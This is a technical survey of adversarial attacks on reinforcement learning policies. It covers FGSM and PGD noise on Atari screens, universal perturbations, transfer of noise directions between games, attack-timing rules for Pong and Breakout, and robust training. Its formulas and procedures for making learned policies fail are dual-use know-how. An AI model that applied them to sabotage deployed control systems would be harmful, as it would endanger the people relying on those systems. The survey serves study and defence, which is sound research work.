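# Adversarial attacks on reinforcement learning policies and the limits of environment-specific heuristics

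## Learned policies, their attackers and the meaning of transfer

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards for its actions, and adjusts itself to collect more. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, now usually a neural network, that chooses an action based on what the agent observes. Researchers have trained policies that play Atari games and Go, control robot arms and steer cars.

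An adversarial attack on a policy is a deliberate attempt to make it fail. The policy under attack is called the victim, and in most experiments it has finished learning and stays fixed during the attack. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) showed that very slight changes to the screen images could make policies that played Atari games well play badly. Later attackers chose when to attack, or entered the game as opponents. Much of their success depends on what a person already knew about the environment, such as that a Pong player is in trouble when the ball is near the paddle, that a car far from the middle of the road is in danger, or how a game is scored. A successful attack may therefore expose a weakness that learned policies have in general, or it may work only because its designer understood one environment well.

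### The decision process, with Pong as the example

An agent's situation is usually modeled as a Markov decision process. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) writes it as a tuple (S, A, P, r, γ). S is the set of environment states, and A is the set of actions available to the agent. P gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The reward function r(s, a) gives the numerical reward for taking action a in state s. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

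In the Atari game Pong, the state is the content of the console's memory, which includes the positions of the ball and the two paddles, the ball's motion and the score. The actions are effectively moving the paddle up, moving it down or leaving it still. The game program determines the transitions. The reward is +1 when the opponent misses the ball, −1 when the agent misses it, and 0 on every other step.

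The return is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is the discount factor and an episode is one game. With γ = 0.99, a point won a hundred steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point won now. Researchers often discount rewards during training but report undiscounted totals, as Huang and colleagues do when they average a victim's score over ten games.

*A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2021) explains "Markov" as the assumption that the environment's next response depends only on the current state and action, however the agent got there. The agent may not have access to that state. It receives an observation, which can be incomplete or wrong. A single Pong screen shows where the ball is but not where it is heading, so Huang and colleagues feed their networks the last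 four screens, shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels with brightness values between 0 and 1. The policy maps this stack of images to an action. Many attackers exploit the gap between the state in the console's memory and the images that reach the network.

Training algorithms differ in what the network learns to compute. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the expected return of each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Algorithms such as A3C, TRPO and PPO train the network to output probabilities over actions directly. Two policies can therefore play Pong equally well even though their internal computations are quite different.

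### How an attack on a policy differs from one on a classifier

Adversarial examples first became known through image classifiers. The attacker looks for the smallest change δ to an image x that makes the classifier's output f(x + δ) differ from f(x), and a single wrong label is enough for the attack to succeed. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) describes several ways in which attacking a policy differs from attacking a classifier.

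A policy's actions change what it observes next. If altered pixels make the policy move a paddle down when it should have moved it up, the next screen shows the paddle in a worse place, and the error may grow even if the attacker does nothing more. The error may also have no lasting effect, because the policy has time to move the paddle back.

A policy also has no correct label, so the attacker aims to reduce its return and changes its actions only as a means to that. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) separates attacks that push the policy's output away from its usual choice from attacks that minimise its total reward. An attack can achieve the first goal without the second. For example, while the ball is travelling away, an attacker could flip the paddle's action at every step without reducing the victim's return.

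The attacker must also choose when to strike. An episode of L steps allows 2^L possible schedules, or about 10³⁰ for a hundred steps. Lin and colleagues state the full problem as choosing switches b₁, …, b_L, each 0 or 1, and perturbations δ₁, …, δ_L to minimize the victim's expected return when it observes s_t + b_tδ_t instead of s_t, with at most Γ switches set to 1. A small Γ shrinks the search (exactly two strikes in a hundred steps leave 4,950 schedules), but the attacker must still work out how each strike would affect the episode many steps later. Lin and colleagues judge the exact problem too hard to solve and use a heuristic instead.

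### What the attacker can touch, know and spend

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets of attack: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. Only the victim's observations and the part of the environment that an opponent controls matter for the experiments ahead. Attacks that corrupt rewards or data during training are a separate subject.

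An observation attack changes the observation the victim receives but not the true state. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) models this setting as a state-adversarial Markov decision process and gives the example of an Atari screen, where changing the pixels does not move any object in the game. Schott and colleagues note that an altered observation therefore affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the victim's decision at that step.

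An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to make one particular victim fail. It acts within the environment, using the same kinds of moves available to any other player. In Pong, it would control the other paddle. Its moves change the true state, so they affect what happens next whatever the victim does. The victim's observations are accurate, so defences that look for corrupted inputs have no corruption to detect.

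Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the victim's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how the network's output would shift with each small change of input. A black-box attacker has neither, but papers differ on what else it may know. Demontis and colleagues reserve "black-box" for an attacker who knows nothing about the system and call everything in between grey-box. The black-box attackers of Huang and colleagues have the game simulator and, in one variant, also the training algorithm, its settings and the network's architecture. The black-box attacker of Zhang and colleagues can run the victim repeatedly and record its rewards. None of these definitions limits what the attacker knows about the environment, so an attack can be black-box towards the victim and still depend on a close understanding of Pong.

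The remaining limit on observation attacks is the perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make to an observation. The norm determines how that change is measured. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no number in the observation may change by more than ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed ε, so the attacker can make larger changes to a few numbers or smaller changes to many.

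In Pong, the policy's input is four screens of 84 × 84 pixels, or d = 28,224 numbers. An ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.001 lets every pixel shift by a thousandth of the brightness range. This is less than one step of an ordinary 8-bit image, so storing the altered screen in that format erases the difference. Huang and colleagues set the matching ℓ2 budget to ε√d, or 0.168, which allows a change of a thousandth on every pixel or a visible change of 0.168 on one. They also test the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes. Its matching budget, εd, is about 28, enough to turn 28 black pixels white.

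Without such matching, comparisons at equal ε can be misleading. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a software library for testing attacks and defences, measures changes to observations in the ℓ∞ norm for policies with discrete actions and in the ℓ2 norm for policies with continuous ones. On an observation of eight numbers, an ℓ∞ limit of ε permits a change with an ℓ2 norm of up to 2.8ε, so the attacker of a discrete policy can make larger changes than the attacker of a continuous policy at the same ε.

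An opponent is limited by the rules of the game and, in a physical simulation, by what its body can do, rather than by a perturbation bound ε.

### Benchmark suites and the places where heuristics enter

Three suites of tasks recur in this literature. The Atari suite contains dozens of Atari 2600 games, in which the policy receives the screen image, chooses among a few joystick actions and earns the game's score. MuJoCo is a physics simulator. In its standard tasks, the policy receives a list of numbers describing the posture and motion of a simulated body, such as the one-legged Hopper or the four-legged Ant, and moves the body by setting continuous forces at its joints. The DeepMind Control suite uses the same physics engine with different bodies and tasks. Every task gives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, which makes returns easier to compare across tasks than Atari scores.

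An environment-specific heuristic is any rule, damage measure, reward or setting that a person chose for an attack using knowledge of one environment. It can enter the attack in six places.

| Place | What a person decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Which steps to attack | Lin and colleagues strike when the victim's preference for its favourite action passes a threshold, which they vary for each game |
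| Damage measure | What counts as harm before the score shows it | Sun and colleagues use the distance between paddle and ball in Pong, and a car's distance from the middle of the road |
| Adversary's reward | What a learned attacker earns points for | Zhang and colleagues pay it the victim's reward with the sign reversed |
| Budget | The norm, ε and any cap on attacked steps | Zhang and colleagues set ε at 0.05, 0.075 or 0.15, depending on the MuJoCo task |
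| Optimiser settings | Learning rates and similar choices | Zhang and colleagues train 100 to 200 adversaries per victim and report the most damaging |
| Rules of the game | Which legal moves or scoring conventions to exploit | An opponent's designer knows how a finished game is counted |

Some of these are easy to replace in a new environment. Reversing the reward requires no insight and can be done in any environment that has a reward function. It is still a choice, though, and *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a black-box attack that learns a tailored reward for the adversary instead. A damage measure such as distance from the middle of the road doesn't apply to Pong, so someone has to invent another. Sun and colleagues tried to avoid this by using the victim's own reward to measure harm, but their predictions of that reward became inaccurate as they looked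 further ahead, and they went back to hand-made measures for each task.

Perturbation budgets are a less obvious case. For images, there is at least a rough argument for a small ε, that a human should not notice the change. Hopper's observation is a list of 11 numbers, so the limit has to come from a judgement about how wrong a sensor could plausibly be. A wide search over optimiser settings avoids choosing them by hand, but it needs many more trial runs against the victim, which a real attacker may not get.

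A heuristic can also be general. Lin and colleagues measure the victim's preference from its own output, without reference to game-specific objects such as balls or paddles. The same rule should apply to any game with a short list of actions, though the threshold may need adjusting.

### Two kinds of transfer

Researchers use "transfer" and related terms for two different achievements, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Perturbation transfer means that the same altered input, or the same trained opponent, works on another victim or task without retraining. Method transfer means that the same procedure works on a new task when someone reruns it there without redesigning it. Huang and colleagues use "transferability" to mean perturbation transfer. Sun and colleagues' description of one of their attacks as domain-agnostic is a claim about method transfer, because they trained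 a fresh adversary for each of two Atari games and four MuJoCo tasks, each time with the reversed reward as its goal.

Either kind of claim also depends on how much the new target differs from the original. From most to least similar, the new target may be a policy trained on the same task by the same algorithm with a different random seed, on the same task by a different algorithm, on another task in the same suite, or on a task in another suite. Huang and colleagues measured perturbation transfer only across seeds and algorithms, so they never tested a perturbation outside the game for which they computed it.

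Perturbation transfer soon stops making sense at the longer distances. Atari games share a screen format, so noise computed for Pong can be added to a frame of Seaquest. In MuJoCo, Hopper's observation has 11 numbers and Ant's has 111, so a perturbation for one can't be added to the other. Walker2d and HalfCheetah both have 17, but the numbers describe different bodies. Only a method can transfer between Atari and MuJoCo, and not all methods do. The timing rule of Lin and colleagues compares the most and least preferred actions on a list, which a policy with continuous actions doesn't have. Sun and colleagues had to train a separate victim with seven fixed steering settings to test the rule in a driving simulator. The distance between suites also varies, since MuJoCo's standard tasks and DeepMind Control share a physics engine and have much more in common with each other than either has with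 Atari.

An attack can also run without error on a new task and do no damage. Mohan and colleagues ran the same attack code on LunarLander, where a craft must touch down gently, and on Highway, a driving task. Their score is roughly the victim's average return over budgets from 0 to 0.05, divided by its return without attack. Against policies trained with SAC, an algorithm for continuous actions, an attack that takes ten small gradient steps lowered the score to 0.59 on LunarLander but left it at 1.00 on Highway. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, lowered the score of DQN policies to 0.79 on LunarLander and 0.97 on Highway.

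Some of the scores make it uncertain whether Highway is the safer environment. Highway's PPO policy scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and every defence, including two defences that badly damaged the SAC policy in the same environment. This could happen if the policy's actions hardly depend on its observations, or if the return hardly depends on its actions. On LunarLander, the PPO policy was so weak before the attacks that they raised its score to between 1.28 and 1.47.

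## Noise on Atari screens and whether it carries over between games

Huang and colleagues took their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from research on image classifiers, where researchers already used it to make adversarial images with little computation. FGSM needs the network's gradient but no information about what the pixels depict, so the same few lines of code run on both Pong and Space Invaders.

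### How small changes to every pixel add up

Suppose a policy scores each action by a weighted sum of the pixel values. Let w be the weights of its preferred action minus those of a rival action. On a screen x, the preferred action leads by w·x, and a perturbation η changes that lead by w·η. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the attacker cuts the lead most by moving every pixel the full ε against the sign of its weight difference, η = −ε sign(w). The lead then falls by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|).

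A Pong policy's input has 28,224 numbers. If the weights for two actions differ by an average of 0.001 in size and ε is 0.01, each number contributes about 0.00001, but together they shift the gap between the two actions' scores by about 0.28, which reverses their order if the leading action was ahead by less than that.

Random noise of the same size has far less effect, because when each pixel moves up or down by ε at random, most of the contributions cancel. Their typical total grows with the square root of the number of pixels. If the weight differences are equal in size, that total is 168 × 0.00001, or about 0.0017.

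FGSM approximates a deep network, which is nonlinear, by a linear function around the current screen x. For a small perturbation η and a loss J that measures how wrong the output is, J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η·∇ₓJ(x). The perturbation that raises this approximate loss most is η = ε sign(∇ₓJ(x)), which takes a single gradient computation. Huang and colleagues say this rough approximation works because deep networks often behave almost linearly over surprisingly wide regions.

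The attack treats the victim's preferred action as the correct label, on the assumption that the victim plays well, and then lowers the probability of that action. With a DQN, a tiny change in the pixels usually leaves the choice of action unchanged, so the gradient is zero. The attacker therefore converts the DQN's action-value estimates into probabilities with a softmax function, but only to calculate the attack.

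Under the ℓ2 norm, the attacker adds a multiple of the gradient itself, ε√d ∇ₓJ/‖∇ₓJ‖₂, so influential pixels change more. Under the ℓ1 norm, the attacker changes the most influential pixels, each as far as it will go, until the total change reaches the limit. In one Pong frame, the ℓ1 attack drew a fake ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball.

The three attacks can differ in strength even though their budgets are matched. In the linear example, ignoring limits on pixel brightness, the largest possible shifts are ε‖w‖₁ under ℓ∞, ε√d‖w‖₂ under ℓ2 and εd·max|wᵢ| under ℓ1. Each is at least as large as the one before it. The ℓ1 attack did the most damage in the experiments, partly because of how its budget was set.

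Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the iterated form of FGSM. The linear approximation gets worse further from the original screen, so PGD takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

δ ← clip(δ + α sign(∇ₓJ(x + δ)), −ε, ε)

Clipping, or projection, brings any pixel that has moved more than ε back to that limit. Researchers still use PGD as a baseline. For example, *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares a newer attack on Pong with PGD at a budget of 1/255, which is one brightness step in an 8-bit image.

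### Losses in the four games

Huang and colleagues attacked policies for Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. For each combination of game and algorithm (DQN, TRPO or A3C), they trained five policies from different random starting weights and kept at most three of those that scored within 80% of the maximum. Only one policy qualified for Seaquest with A3C. Every policy used the same network layout, with two convolutional layers followed by a layer of 256 units.

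All the combinations were vulnerable. In many cases, ℓ∞ noise with a budget of 0.001 cut the policy's score by at least half. DQN policies lost more than the others, especially under ℓ∞ noise in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The paper gives the losses for each game and algorithm only as graphs.

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives exact figures from a later rerun, which used FGSM as a baseline on the same four games with the same network layout for the victims. The stated budget for Atari was an ℓ2 norm of 1.5, which matches an ε of about 0.009 on the 2017 scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The table gives average scores over ten runs, before and under attack, when the attacker has access to the victim's network.

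| Game | DQN | A3C | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19.8 → −20.3 | 21.0 → −20.4 | 20.6 → −20.5 |
| Chopper Command | 3,556 → 401 | 3,864 → 468 | 3,615 → 470 |
| Seaquest | 2,385 → 17 | 2,857 → 65 | 1,857 → 78 |
| Space Invaders | 1,005 → 124 | 1,185 → 136 | 1,456 → 138 |

Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so these policies went from winning nearly every point to losing nearly every point. In the other games, the policies lost 87% to 99% of their scores. DQN is no longer clearly the weakest algorithm, probably because this budget is large enough to make all of them fail.

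There is good evidence that the method also transfers outside Atari. He and colleagues ran FGSM on DeepMind Control tasks, with policies that received 84 × 84 color images, and it did well in every task when the attacker had the victim's network. The attacker has to choose a norm and a budget, but doesn't need to know where the ball is or how the game keeps score.

The drawback of this generality is that FGSM treats each step separately. It makes the current best action less likely but ignores which action replaces it and what happens afterwards. If the replacement is nearly as good, the attacker gains little. In 2018, Pattanaik and colleagues changed the loss so that the noise raises the probability of the action with the lowest estimated return, but their attack still plans only one step at a time. Later attacks added noise only at selected steps, and Zhang and colleagues proved that step-by-step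 attacks can miss the worst case.

### Noise computed from someone else's policy

Huang and colleagues also tested attackers who could not inspect the victim's network. Each attacker trained its own policy for the same game, computed FGSM noise from that policy's gradient on the victim's current screen, and added the noise to that screen. The researchers tried every pairing of their best policies.

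Noise from a policy trained by the same algorithm with a different random seed did less damage than noise from the victim's own gradient. Noise from a policy trained by another algorithm did even less, although it still lowered scores significantly in most games, particularly at larger budgets. For most games and algorithms, however, the ℓ1 attack worked nearly as well with a network trained by another algorithm as with the victim's own. A few strongly altered pixels can look like a game object, as the fake ball did, and any policy that has learned to follow the ball might respond to them.

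All these policies had the same network layout. He and colleagues computed their noise from substitute policies whose layouts differed from the victim's, and the results varied widely by game. In Pong, FGSM noise computed from the victim's own network had cut scores to about −20, but noise from a substitute left them between 18.4 and 20.3. In Chopper Command, the victims lost about 40% of their scores with substitute noise, compared with almost 90% with noise from their own networks. The DQN policy's score in Breakout fell from 356 to 118 with substitute noise and to 34 with noise from its own network.

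The substitutes were also trained with different algorithms from the victims, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of layout. It does show that noise can fail to transfer even between two policies that play the same game well. On DeepMind Control, FGSM noise also lost much of its effect when computed from a substitute, most of all in Humanoid, Pendulum and Walker.

### One pattern for every screen

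FGSM is harder to use in practice when the policy's input is a stack of four frames. The attacker can compute noise for the stack only after the fourth frame arrives, and by then the agent has already stored the other three. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul and Marchal, 2021) points out that the attacker therefore has to rewrite the agent's memory. Speed is less of a problem, since computing the noise for a DQN policy in Pong takes about 1.3 milliseconds and the attacker has about 16 milliseconds available.

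The attacker can avoid the difficulty with a universal perturbation, a single pattern δ computed in advance and added to every screen. *CIVA* (2026) describes a version that maximizes the average loss over a collection of recorded screens while keeping every pixel change within ε. The procedure is the PGD loop, except that at each step the attacker averages the gradient over a batch of screens instead of using the gradient for one.

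Tekgul and Marchal built their patterns differently. They recorded one episode and kept the screens on which the victim's estimates for its actions differed most. They went through those screens one at a time, and whenever the current pattern failed to change the victim's action, they added the smallest change that would and clipped the result to the budget. They stopped once the pattern changed the action on 95% of the screens. One variant used a separate pattern for each of the four frames in the stack, and another used the same pattern for all four.

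They tested policies trained with DQN, PPO and A2C on Pong, Breakout and Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road. Random noise had no significant effect. The variant with separate patterns at least halved the score in every case at ε = 0.004 and above. At ε = 0.01 it lowered a DQN policy's score from 21 to −21 in Pong, the same as FGSM, and from 34 to 2.1 in Freeway, where FGSM lowered it to 0. Schott and colleagues say more generally that universal patterns take almost no computation to apply but do less damage than noise made for each observation. They also describe a related attack called CopyCAT, in which the attacker prepares one pattern for each action it might want the victim to take.

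Part of this success comes from the fixed layouts and similar episodes of Atari games. Tekgul and Marchal also tried a simpler universal attack, which averages the gradient over some early screens and takes the sign of the result. It did well on the Atari games, but on the varied photographs of ImageNet it fooled a classifier at most 30% of the time, compared with 78% for the method that adds small changes screen by screen.

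The universal attacks had to be redesigned for robot control. Policies for MuJoCo tasks have no list of action values, so Tekgul and Marchal made the patterns lower the output of a different network that estimates the return from each state. Lowering that estimate doesn't necessarily make the policy act badly. On Walker2d and Humanoid, they needed budgets of about 0.2 to disrupt the policies effectively.

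### Directions from another game

A universal pattern computed on some screens of a game also works on other screens of that game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Markov decision processes), Korkmaz (2022) asked whether a pattern could also work in a different game.

A pattern v is a high-sensitivity direction if shifting the screen slightly along v sharply lowers the victim's expected return, while a random shift of the same size hardly matters. A linear policy, which scores each action by a weighted sum of the pixels and picks the highest score, shows how one pattern can have this effect on every screen. Suppose the attacker adds εw_b to the screen, where w_b is the weights for action b. The score of b rises by ε‖w_b‖², and the scores of the other actions rise less if their weights are not too similar to those of b. If ε is large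 enough, the policy chooses b on every screen, and the return falls sharply if b is often a bad move. With thousands of pixels, a random pattern is nearly at right angles to each action's weights, so it barely changes the scores.

To compute a direction for a real policy, Korkmaz took a random screen from a random episode and searched for a small change that would make the policy choose a different action. One search method, from Carlini and Wagner, minimizes c·J(s′) + ‖s′ − s‖₂², where s is the original screen, s′ is the altered one, J is a function that decreases as the policy moves away from its original choice, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The other, the elastic-net method, adds a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the change, which concentrates the change on fewer pixels.

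She then scaled the resulting pattern to a fixed ℓ2 length κ and added it to every screen of another episode, in the same game or a different one. As a control, she used Gaussian noise of the same length, and she set κ low enough that this noise did little harm. The victims were policies for six Atari games trained with double DQN, a refinement of DQN. Her measure of harm, called impact, is 0 when the victim keeps its normal score and 1 when it scores as badly as it would by choosing the worst action at every step. Each result is an average over ten episodes.

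In the table, the first figure in each pair comes from the elastic-net method and the second from Carlini and Wagner's.

| Victim's game | Gaussian noise | New direction at every step | One direction, same game | One direction, another game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.08 | 0.65 / 0.69 | 0.76 / 0.12 | 0.50 / 0.02 |
| RoadRunner | 0.03 | 0.82 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.65 | 0.82 / 0.92 |
| JamesBond | 0.04 | 0.10 / 0.04 | 0.61 / 0.02 | 0.91 / 0.30 |
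| CrazyClimber | 0.05 | 0.75 / 0.65 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.04 |
| TimePilot | 0.03 | 0.82 / 0.33 | 0.52 / 0.23 | 0.31 / 0.02 |
| Pong | 0.05 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.97 |

How much a direction from one game harms play in another depends heavily on how the attacker computes it. Directions computed with the elastic-net method did much more harm than random noise in all six games, but those computed with Carlini and Wagner's method did no more harm than random noise in BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot.

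The results were strangest in JamesBond, where fresh elastic-net noise for every screen had an impact of only 0.10, while a single pattern from the same game had an impact of 0.61 and one from a different game 0.91. Korkmaz traced the difference between the first two to the victim's actions. The fresh noise produced a different wrong action on each screen, while the fixed pattern kept pushing the policy towards one action, which stopped the character from jumping far enough to clear obstacles. In CrazyClimber, the repeated action left the player stuck in a place that almost any other move would have escaped. Noise made separately for each screen can therefore do less damage than a fixed pattern that keeps causing the same mistake.

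Counts of the changed actions support this account. In CrazyClimber, 71% of the changes went to a single action, and in JamesBond 35% did. In RoadRunner, 28% went to the two actions that move the player directly left, compared with the roughly 11% expected if changes were spread evenly over the game's 18 actions. Korkmaz reads these shifts as evidence of "non-robust features", patterns too faint for a person to see that still help the policy choose actions. Because noise directions carry over between games, she argues that these features belong to the training environments and that policies for different games learn related ones.

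The counts fit that reading, but they also make the impact figures harder to interpret. How much repeating an action harms the agent depends on the game. A pattern from another game may do more damage than one made for the game being played because it makes the agent repeat a more harmful action, even if the two games have no features in common.

### Victims trained to resist noise

Korkmaz also added directions from ordinary policies to the screens of policies trained for robustness with SA-DDQN. This method adds a penalty when a small change to the screen could make another action look better than the current choice. Directions from an ordinary policy in the same game had impacts of 0.40 in RoadRunner, 1.00 in Pong and 0.76 in BankHeist. Directions from a different game had impacts of 0.55, 0.66 and 0.24, respectively. The impact of Gaussian noise stayed below 0.07.

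Impacts of 0.24 and 0.40 suggest some overlap between the sensitive directions of the robust and ordinary policies, but they don't support her conclusion that the directions are exactly the same. The budgets are also measured differently. SA-DDQN protects against changes up to a fixed limit on each pixel, and an elastic-net pattern of a given ℓ2 length can exceed that limit on the few pixels it alters.

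Robust policies can fail quickly once the noise exceeds the limit they were trained for, though in some games they degrade slowly. Tekgul and Marchal tested policies trained with the same penalty. In Pong, the robust policy kept its perfect score of 21 under every attack at ε = 0.01, its training limit, but universal patterns lowered its score to about −20.6 at ε = 0.02. The robust Freeway policy still scored more than 29 at ε = 0.02 and about 21 at ε = 0.05.

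Robustness of this kind can also reduce performance. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary and robust training on four MuJoCo tasks. Without any attack, the robustly trained policies received between 32% and 72% less reward. The ordinary policies were still highly vulnerable, so newer training algorithms have not removed the weakness found in 2017. *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (2023) cites the shared directions as a reason to try detecting altered screens instead of training policies to withstand them.

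### Blurred, tilted and shifted screens

If policies are fragile in many directions, an attacker may not need a gradient. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) tested ordinary image changes that don't depend on the policy being attacked: brightness and contrast, blur, rotation, small shifts, compression artifacts and a slight change of perspective. The games were BankHeist, JamesBond, Pong, Riverraid and TimePilot.

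Shifting or rotating the screen did about as much harm as computed noise, and sometimes more. Shifting the JamesBond screen by one pixel had an impact of 0.87, compared with 0.45 for Carlini and Wagner's method. Shifting the Pong screen two pixels along one axis and one pixel along the other had the maximum impact of 1.00. Rotations of 1.4 to 5 degrees had impacts from 0.58 to nearly 1.00.

These attacks use no information about the victim's network, but their settings varied by game. Korkmaz rotated the screen by 1.4 degrees in BankHeist and 5 degrees in TimePilot, and she used a separate pair of brightness and contrast values for almost every game. An attacker facing a new game would have to find suitable values for it, which is a mild form of environment-specific tuning. The attacker could do this by search, without understanding the game.

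She also argues that robust training makes policies more fragile to such changes, but the evidence is mixed. At the settings chosen for ordinary policies, the two kinds of policy mostly did equally badly, and blur barely affected the SA-DDQN policy for BankHeist, with an impact of 0.003 against 0.98 for the ordinary one. The evidence for greater fragility comes from varying the strength of each change. Over a range of small brightness increases, for instance, a robust policy's performance collapsed while an ordinary policy's barely changed.

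These results also weaken the case for features shared between games. If a one-pixel shift can ruin a policy, many other systematic changes that never appeared in training may do the same, including a pattern computed in another game. Gaussian noise is a weak control because, in 28,224 dimensions, it has only a very small component in any particular direction. A stronger control would keep the size and sparseness of the computed pattern but scramble its position on the screen.

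### Shared features or shared networks

The six games in the 2022 experiments also share a screen format, and their policies use similar networks trained with the same algorithm. A standard DQN begins with 8 × 8 pixel filters applied every four pixels. Noise that activates many of these filters in one game could activate similar filters in another, even if the games had no useful visual pattern in common.

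Korkmaz varied the network only slightly. In Pong, she computed directions from one version of double DQN and tested them on four versions, including the original. The impacts were all 1.0 for directions from Pong and at least 0.966 for directions from another game. The versions differ in how they replay past experience during training and in how their last layers combine estimates, but the layers that process the image stay much the same. Pong is also a poor test for differences between versions, because her Pong policies collapsed under almost every perturbation except Gaussian noise.

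Noise can fail to carry over even between policies for the same game. In *FLARE*, Tekgul and Asokan (2023) looked for universal patterns that do not transfer, because an owner could use them to recognize a stolen copy of a policy. Their six victim policies played Pong or MsPacman and were trained with A2C, DQN or PPO. For each victim, they trained five more policies with the same algorithm and network layout, then searched for patterns that changed the victim's actions but not those of the others. On the altered screens, unmodified copies of the victim nearly always chose the same action as the original, while independently trained policies did so less than half the time on average.

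Most patterns at ε = 0.05 failed to make an independent policy act like the victim, even without the search for non-transferring patterns. The exception was PPO policies in Pong. At ε = 0.1 and above, the patterns transferred in the cases tested. Tekgul and Asokan measured agreement between actions, not loss of score, so a pattern could have made an independent policy play badly and still counted as failing to transfer if that policy's actions differed from the victim's. Their results are compatible with widespread harm, but are harder to reconcile with the idea that the environment determines which directions are sensitive and which action each direction triggers, since policies trained on the same game should then agree most.

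*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) interprets the shared directions as a sign that policies learn an approximately linear structure. That would help explain why a pattern from one screen works on another, but it leaves open whether the structure comes from the games or from the networks. If directions computed from an untrained network with the same layout did as much damage as directions from a trained policy, the games would be an unlikely cause. Attacking a policy that uses a different kind of image-processing network would help test whether the structure comes from the network.

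## Choosing the moment to attack in Pong, Breakout and a driving simulator

Most of the attacks on Atari policies described so far alter every screen, but a game of Pong has long stretches in which a wrong move does the victim no harm. An attacker who strikes only when a mistake would harm the victim can alter far fewer screens and is harder to detect. The attacker must recognize those moments in advance. The first methods identified them from the victim's output. A later method used a person's description of danger in each game, and is the clearest case in this literature of hand-made knowledge about the environment.

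### Striking when the victim has a strong preference

Choosing both the steps to attack and the noise to add was a mixed-integer problem too hard to solve, so Lin and colleagues split it into two problems, when to attack and how to attack, and used a simple rule for each.

Their timing rule uses the gap between the victim's most and least preferred actions:

c(s) = max π(s, a) − min π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and the maximum and minimum are taken over all actions. The attacker attacks whenever c(s) reaches a threshold β. Suppose β is 0.8 and a Pong policy gives probabilities of 0.90 to moving up, 0.07 to staying still and 0.03 to moving down. Then c(s) is 0.87, and the attacker attacks. If the probabilities are 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31 instead, c(s) is 0.05 and the attacker waits. The rule assumes that a well-trained policy has a strong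 preference only when the choice of action matters.

The attacker uses Carlini and Wagner's method to make the victim choose its least preferred action. The gap therefore compares the action the victim would have taken with the one the attacker will induce. In one game of Pong, noise at step 84, when the ball was close to the paddle, changed an upward move into a downward one, and the victim missed. Noise at step 25, when the ball was far away, did not affect the score.

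For a DQN, Lin and colleagues compute the gap by applying a softmax to the network's value estimates, so it depends on the scale of the rewards. Estimates of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0 give a gap of 0.32. If every reward were ten times larger, the estimates would be 20, 15 and 10, and the gap would be 0.99. The softmax has a temperature setting that could correct for this, but Lin and colleagues left it at 1 in every game. Many DQN agents train on rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, which reduces the problem.

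The attack was tested on DQN and A3C policies for Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. On average, attacking about 25% of the steps lowered the score as much as attacking all of them. The 25% figure came from trying many values of β and picking the lowest attack rate that matched the full attack. An attacker would need similar trial runs for a new game.

The comparison with attacking every step also doesn't show how much the timing contributed, since attacking a random quarter of the steps might have been enough. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, ran a more informative comparison on an A3C policy for Pong. Adding FGSM noise to every tenth frame, or about 125 times per game, was not very effective. Adding it only when the victim's estimate of its future return was above 1.4 did much more damage, with about 120 injections per game.

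The idea was to disrupt the victim when it was close to winning a point. However, a high estimated return doesn't mean the next action matters, because the victim may be about to score whatever it does. The threshold of 1.4 is also tied to Pong's scoring and would mean something different in a game that awards hundreds of points at a time.

*Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) replaced the gap with the entropy of the victim's action probabilities, −Σ p log p, divided by its largest possible value. The result is 1 when all actions are equally likely and close to 0 when one action has nearly all the probability. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 give about 0.35. The attack occurs when the value is below a threshold, and a genetic algorithm uses only the victim's outputs to search for pixels to change.

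In Breakout, changing a single pixel in an average of six frames, about 1% of the game, cut a DQN policy's score from 224 to 13.7. A PPO policy also lost much of its score after changes to 27 frames. The attacks could set the pixel to any brightness value, so the change to that pixel could be large.

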